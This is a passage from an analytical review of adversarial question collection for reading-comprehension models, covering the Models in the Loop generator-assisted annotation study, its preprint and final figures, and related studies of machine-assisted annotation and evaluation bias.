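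Other questions used sentences that are hard to parse, including ones whose last word forces the reader to reinterpret everything before it. A third group needed some reasoning about numbers, dates, lists or everyday facts. In one passage, the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where it was on June 13, 1935. The model matched the day and month and answered "Dixie Tabernacle".

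This is the same sort of shortcut that adversarial data collection was meant to remove. Training on hundreds of thousands of synthetic adversarial questions made such shortcuts harder for a crowdworker to expose in a minute or so, but models still relied on them instead of reading the passage. Kovatchev and colleagues point out that short passages help conceal the problem, because a model can't pick the wrong person when the text mentions only one.

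How much these failures matter depends on whether anyone would ask such questions. Romero Diaz and colleagues found the model extremely difficult to fool and often resorted to contorted sentences, one of which begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They suspected that such data would be of little practical use and suggested that annotation platforms score questions for naturalness. Kovatchev and colleagues accept that successful attacks use unusual language but consider them fair, since people can understand unusual sentences and sometimes need to use them. They add that a question can seem odd only because the reader can see the passage. Someone asking an automated assistant where a show was playing on a certain date doesn't know which dates the source text mentions.

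The Opry question supports their case because a model that fails on it has a defect that ordinary users will encounter. The Buffy question doesn't support it, but a single error rate, validated or not, counts failures on both questions equally.

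## Does a question generator help people write better adversarial questions?

The contest teams found weaknesses that hundreds of thousands of synthetic questions had not removed. Bartolo and colleagues had already worried that purely synthetic questions lack variety and may not help other models, so in *Models in the Loop* they returned to having people write the questions, with the generator as an assistant. With the best version of the assistant, workers wrote adversarial questions faster than unaided workers wrote ordinary ones, and their questions fooled the model about three times as often. Those questions also make better training data on some tests but not on others.

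### Writing one question

A worker has to write five questions about a passage from Wikipedia. One of the paper's examples uses a passage about golf, according to which par for a hole always allows for one tee shot and two putts. The worker highlights "two" as the answer and asks the assistant for a question. It suggests "How many strokes are needed to make par?", which doesn't fit, because no hole has a par below three. The worker could ask for another suggestion, but instead changes this one to ask for the number of putts. An ELECTRA model trained with SynQA then tries to answer. If it answers incorrectly, and checkers later confirm that the question is valid, the worker earns a 50-cent bonus.

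The assistant is a BART generator like the one in the 2021 study, but the team switched from beam search to nucleus sampling because beam search had produced suggestions that were too similar to each other. Nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the smallest group of likely words whose probabilities together reach 75%. To avoid delays, the team generated a stock of questions in advance for the answers workers were likely to choose. The generator produced new ones only when that stock ran out or a worker picked an unexpected answer.

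### Ranking the suggestions

The generator can write many questions for the same answer, so the software needs a rule for which to show first. The team tried three:

- Likelihood ranking starts with the question the generator considers most probable. These questions tend to be simple and well formed.
- Adversarial ranking tries the questions on the question-answering model in advance. It starts with those for which the model's answer has the lowest F1 against the intended one.
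- Uncertainty ranking starts with the questions for which the model has the least confidence in its own answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Adversarial ranking will often put faulty questions first, because it nearly reverses the roundtrip check, which discards every question that a second model gets wrong. The earlier example "Who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor?", with the answer "Derek Jacobi", would probably rank high, since no model that interprets the passage correctly would give that answer. In a fully automatic system this would fill the training set with errors, but a person can repair the question. Bartolo and colleagues suspected that repairing a confusing question might be a better way to get a hard one than starting from a good question that the model answers easily.

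In some settings the assistant also suggested an answer, using self-attention labelling, the method from the 2021 study. The worker then began with a complete question and answer and could change either. These "answer prompts" made the job more like reviewing than writing.

### Twenty ways to collect questions

The experiment compared twenty settings. Two had no assistant; workers wrote ordinary questions in one and tried to fool the model in the other. Three added an assistant trained on SQuAD to ordinary collection, one for each ranking rule. Nine added an assistant to adversarial collection, one for each combination of ranking rule and generator training data (SQuAD, AdversarialQA or both). The last six also used answer prompts, with generators trained on AdversarialQA or on both datasets.

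The team randomly assigned workers to settings and gave them all the same base pay. Three other workers checked each question. In the final version, 1,559 people contributed to the datasets, and each setting produced 2,000 validated questions. The team then trained a new ELECTRA model on each dataset to see how much the model could learn from it.

The preprint reported results from 1,000 questions per setting. The table compares its figures with the final ones for four settings. Both assistants in the table were trained on AdversarialQA and offered answer prompts. Times are medians per question, and the fooling rate is the validated model error rate.

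| Setting | Preprint: time | Preprint: fooling rate | Final: time | Final: fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, no assistant | 56.3 s | 0.63% | 57.2 s | 0.63% |
| Adversarial questions, no assistant | 61.2 s | 1.62% | 61.5 s | 1.86% |
| Adversarial, assistant with likelihood ranking | 49.9 s | 6.08% | 38.5 s | 5.63% |
| Adversarial, assistant with adversarial ranking | 43.8 s | 2.22% | 44.2 s | 9.46% |

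In the final abstract, published in July 2022, Bartolo and colleagues report a speed-up of over 30% and a more than fivefold rise in the fooling rate. As in the 2021 study, the two figures come from different settings. With likelihood ranking, workers were 37.4% faster than unaided adversarial workers, and their fooling rate was three times as high. With adversarial ranking, the fooling rate was five times as high, but the time saving was only 28%. Combining the figures is less misleading here than in the earlier abstract, because workers with either assistant clearly outperformed unaided workers on both measures.

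The fivefold figure is less reliable than it looks. In the preprint, adversarial ranking with answer prompts had a fooling rate of only 2.22%, the lowest of the six settings with answer prompts. In the final version the rate was more than four times as high, a bigger change than doubling a sample should usually produce. With an average of about 78 contributors per setting, a few unusually skilled or persistent people could have caused much of the increase, as could a change in how the team collected the later questions. The rate for likelihood ranking barely changed between versions, so a threefold improvement is the safer estimate.

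Adversarial ranking also gives workers an advantage over unaided ones by showing them questions that the target model has already failed. A worker can sometimes succeed just by recognising a valid question and submitting it. This is a legitimate way to find errors efficiently, but the fooling rate then partly measures the machine's search.

### Where the time savings came from

The preprint's results for the other settings suggest that answer prompts account for most of the extra speed. Without them, seven of the nine assisted adversarial settings were slower than unaided work, probably because people needed time to read and repair difficult suggestions. Adding answer prompts reduced the median time in all six settings where the team tried them, and made five of the six faster than unaided work. In all fifteen assisted adversarial settings, the fooling rate was higher than the 1.62% for unaided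 work.

Time per successful question reflects both how quickly workers write questions and how often those questions fool the model. In the preprint, it was about 81 minutes for unaided workers and 18 minutes for those using the AdversarialQA assistant with likelihood ranking and answer prompts.

Workers did not use the assistant for every question. They requested an average of 0.59 suggestions per question with likelihood ranking and 0.88 with adversarial ranking, so with likelihood ranking they made no request for at least 41% of questions. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having an assistant available, which may be smaller than its effect on the questions where workers used it.

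### What a model learned from the questions

The fastest adversarial setting also produced the largest gains on the harder test questions. A model trained on its 2,000 questions outscored one trained on adversarial questions written without assistance by 6.1 F1 points on AdversarialQA's BERT subset and 3.8 on the RoBERTa subset.

On other tests the assistant did not help. Of all twenty settings, unaided adversarial questions gave the best results on the MRQA datasets (average F1 of 58.8) and the BiDAF subset (53.0). The fastest assisted setting averaged 55.9 on MRQA. In all six settings with an assistant trained only on AdversarialQA, the model did better than the unaided baseline on DROP, another adversarial dataset, and worse on SearchQA, which is built from quiz-show clues and web search results. The assistant seems to have made the questions more like its own training data.

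Adding ordinary questions can recover most of that loss. When the team added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the fastest assisted setting scored 59.7 on MRQA, compared with 60.1 for the unaided one, and 53.9 on the BiDAF subset, compared with 53.2. The best assisted settings reached 61.0 on MRQA and 55.4 on the BiDAF subset. This matches what Kaushik and colleagues had found. A developer would nearly always have ordinary questions to add, so the deficit matters less than the first comparison suggests. But even the best of the eighteen assisted settings then beats unaided work on MRQA by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

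The gains on the BERT and RoBERTa subsets are larger, but the test favours the assistant. The assistant was trained on AdversarialQA, and the test questions come from the same project, so its suggestions reflect the style of the test. The assistant also depends on tens of thousands of adversarial questions that people wrote without help, and anyone who has those questions could train a model on them directly. The study trained its models on the new questions either alone or with SQuAD, so it doesn't show how much the assisted questions would add to a model already trained on AdversarialQA.

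An assistant trained only on SQuAD avoids some of this dependence. In the preprint, Bartolo and colleagues reported that it could bring ordinary collection close to the results of adversarial collection, with no adversarial data and no model for workers to beat. The MRQA results for the larger datasets are less encouraging. The best of the three settings averaged 54.3, compared with 52.0 for unaided ordinary questions and 58.8 for unaided adversarial ones. The method also relied indirectly on adversarial data, because two of the ranking rules use the question-answering model, which had been trained on AdversarialQA and SynQA.

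The study also gives little direct evidence on variety, which was the original reason for bringing people back. Bartolo and colleagues treat the fooling rate as an indicator of diversity, but a high rate could come from a hundred versions of one successful trick. The MRQA results are a better guide, since training on a varied dataset should help a model with unfamiliar kinds of question. The assistants made little difference to those results.

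### Kiela's "new paradigm"

In his 2022 talk, Kiela presented the results with more confidence. He wrote on his slides that the method gives much better data than ordinary collection, and better data than adversarial collection without an assistant, at about the cost of ordinary collection. He then asked whether this is a "new paradigm". He summarised the improvement as a rise in the fooling rate from 0.63% to 6.08% and a drop in the time per question from 56.3 to 43.8 seconds.

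Those are the preprint's figures, but the end point combines two settings, and no group of workers achieved both numbers. The 6.08% fooling rate came from likelihood ranking, which took 49.9 seconds, and the 43.8 seconds came from adversarial ranking, which had a fooling rate of 2.22%. The final results still support the slide's point about speed, because likelihood ranking reached 5.63% at 38.5 seconds, compared with 57.2 seconds for ordinary questions.

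Writing time is only part of what a question costs. Successful workers earn bonuses, three people have to check every question, and somebody must pay for the adversarial data that trains the assistant. A large project could spread the cost of that data over many questions, but a small one in a new language or subject could not. "Better data" here means only questions that fool the model more often and teach it more about other adversarial questions.

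### Other ways of sharing the work

Earlier attempts to help annotators had been discouraging. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, asked professional annotators to write sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. One version gave annotators a copy of the given sentence to edit, and another gave them a similar sentence that a search system had found. Neither saved time. Annotators took three to four minutes per set of sentences in every version.

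The team trained RoBERTa on 8,500 examples from each version and then on eight other language tasks. The average score was 72.2 when annotators had started from empty boxes, and 69.6 and 70.3 when they had started from the two kinds of pre-filled text. But the edited sentences contained fewer accidental clues. A model given only the annotator's sentence should have had to guess, but it was right 57.9% of the time with the ordinary data, compared with 40.4% when annotators had edited a copy.

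This seems to contradict the results for question writing, but differences between the studies could explain it. A copied sentence gives the annotator no idea for a new example, whereas the assistant proposes a whole question. Bowman's team also judged its data on unfamiliar tasks, so its test is more like MRQA, where the assistant brought no clear gain either, than like AdversarialQA. The two studies' results differ much more on speed than on how well the data transfer.

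Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) gave the machine a larger role in *WANLI*, with more success. They used the language model GPT-3 to write new examples for the same kind of inference task. They first found existing examples on which a trained model's predictions had varied during training, and gave GPT-3 small groups of them to imitate. They then kept the half of GPT-3's output on which the trained model's predictions had varied most, which resembles ranking by uncertainty. Two workers labelled each remaining example and could revise it.

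The resulting dataset had 107,885 examples. RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests after training on it than after training on MultiNLI, an ordinary dataset almost four times as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, which detects models that rely on shared words, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on a test of adversarial examples written by people.

Only 3.54% of the final examples contain a human revision. Workers tried to revise more often than that, but the team kept a revision only when both workers had revised the example. In pilot studies, workers who revised freely often brought back the familiar patterns that the project was trying to avoid. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are more useful for judging and correcting examples than for inventing them. That fits the time savings from answer prompts, but their evidence doesn't show how much the people contributed, because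 they did not test the parts of the process separately. Models trained on their dataset also beat models trained on mixtures of MultiNLI and adversarial examples that people had written without an assistant, on every test that was unfamiliar to both models. But those adversarial examples came from an earlier project, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a machine do the writing.

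### How suggestions affect judgement

Later studies of annotation with large language models show that suggestions can change what people decide. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Workers averaged 54.3 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may account for part of the increase. The suggestions made workers more confident and strongly influenced their choices. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's rose from 40% without help to between 81% and 87% with suggestions. Using the assisted labels as the correct answers raised GPT-4's F1 from 47 to 79, although the model's own labels had not changed.

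Suggestions do save time in some annotation tasks. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *AnnoABSA*, found that expert annotators took 24.2 seconds per example with a language model's suggestions and 34.8 seconds without them, a saving of 30.5%. The annotators marked each aspect of a review, such as the food or the service, and the opinion about it. A good suggestion can replace a lot of clicking in that task, much as an answer prompt replaces the search for an answer.

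Question writing is partly protected from the problem that Schroeder and colleagues found. The answer has to be a span of the passage, which leaves less room for interpretation than a theme does, and three other people check it, so they will often catch a bad suggestion that a worker has accepted. But many workers could still accept the same kind of good suggestion, which would reduce variety without making any single question invalid. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from their text, guards against the model's influence on annotators by showing them its output only after they have made their own judgement. That could work for checkers, but it would defeat the purpose of an assistant meant to give writers a first idea.

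Evaluation can also mislead when the test labels come from the same source as the assistant's training data. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an imperfect AI system. The system's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against labels from the public collection that had also supplied its training data. A separate panel of radiologists then graded the images. On the 27 that the panel considered clear, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance.

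The sample of clear images was small and the radiologists often disagreed at first, so the study doesn't prove that the original gain was false. But it shows why the choice of test matters for the annotation assistant. The assistant was trained on AdversarialQA and produced its largest gains on AdversarialQA's own tests. On MRQA, a more independent test, the assisted questions did about as well as unaided ones once the team had added ordinary questions to both sets.
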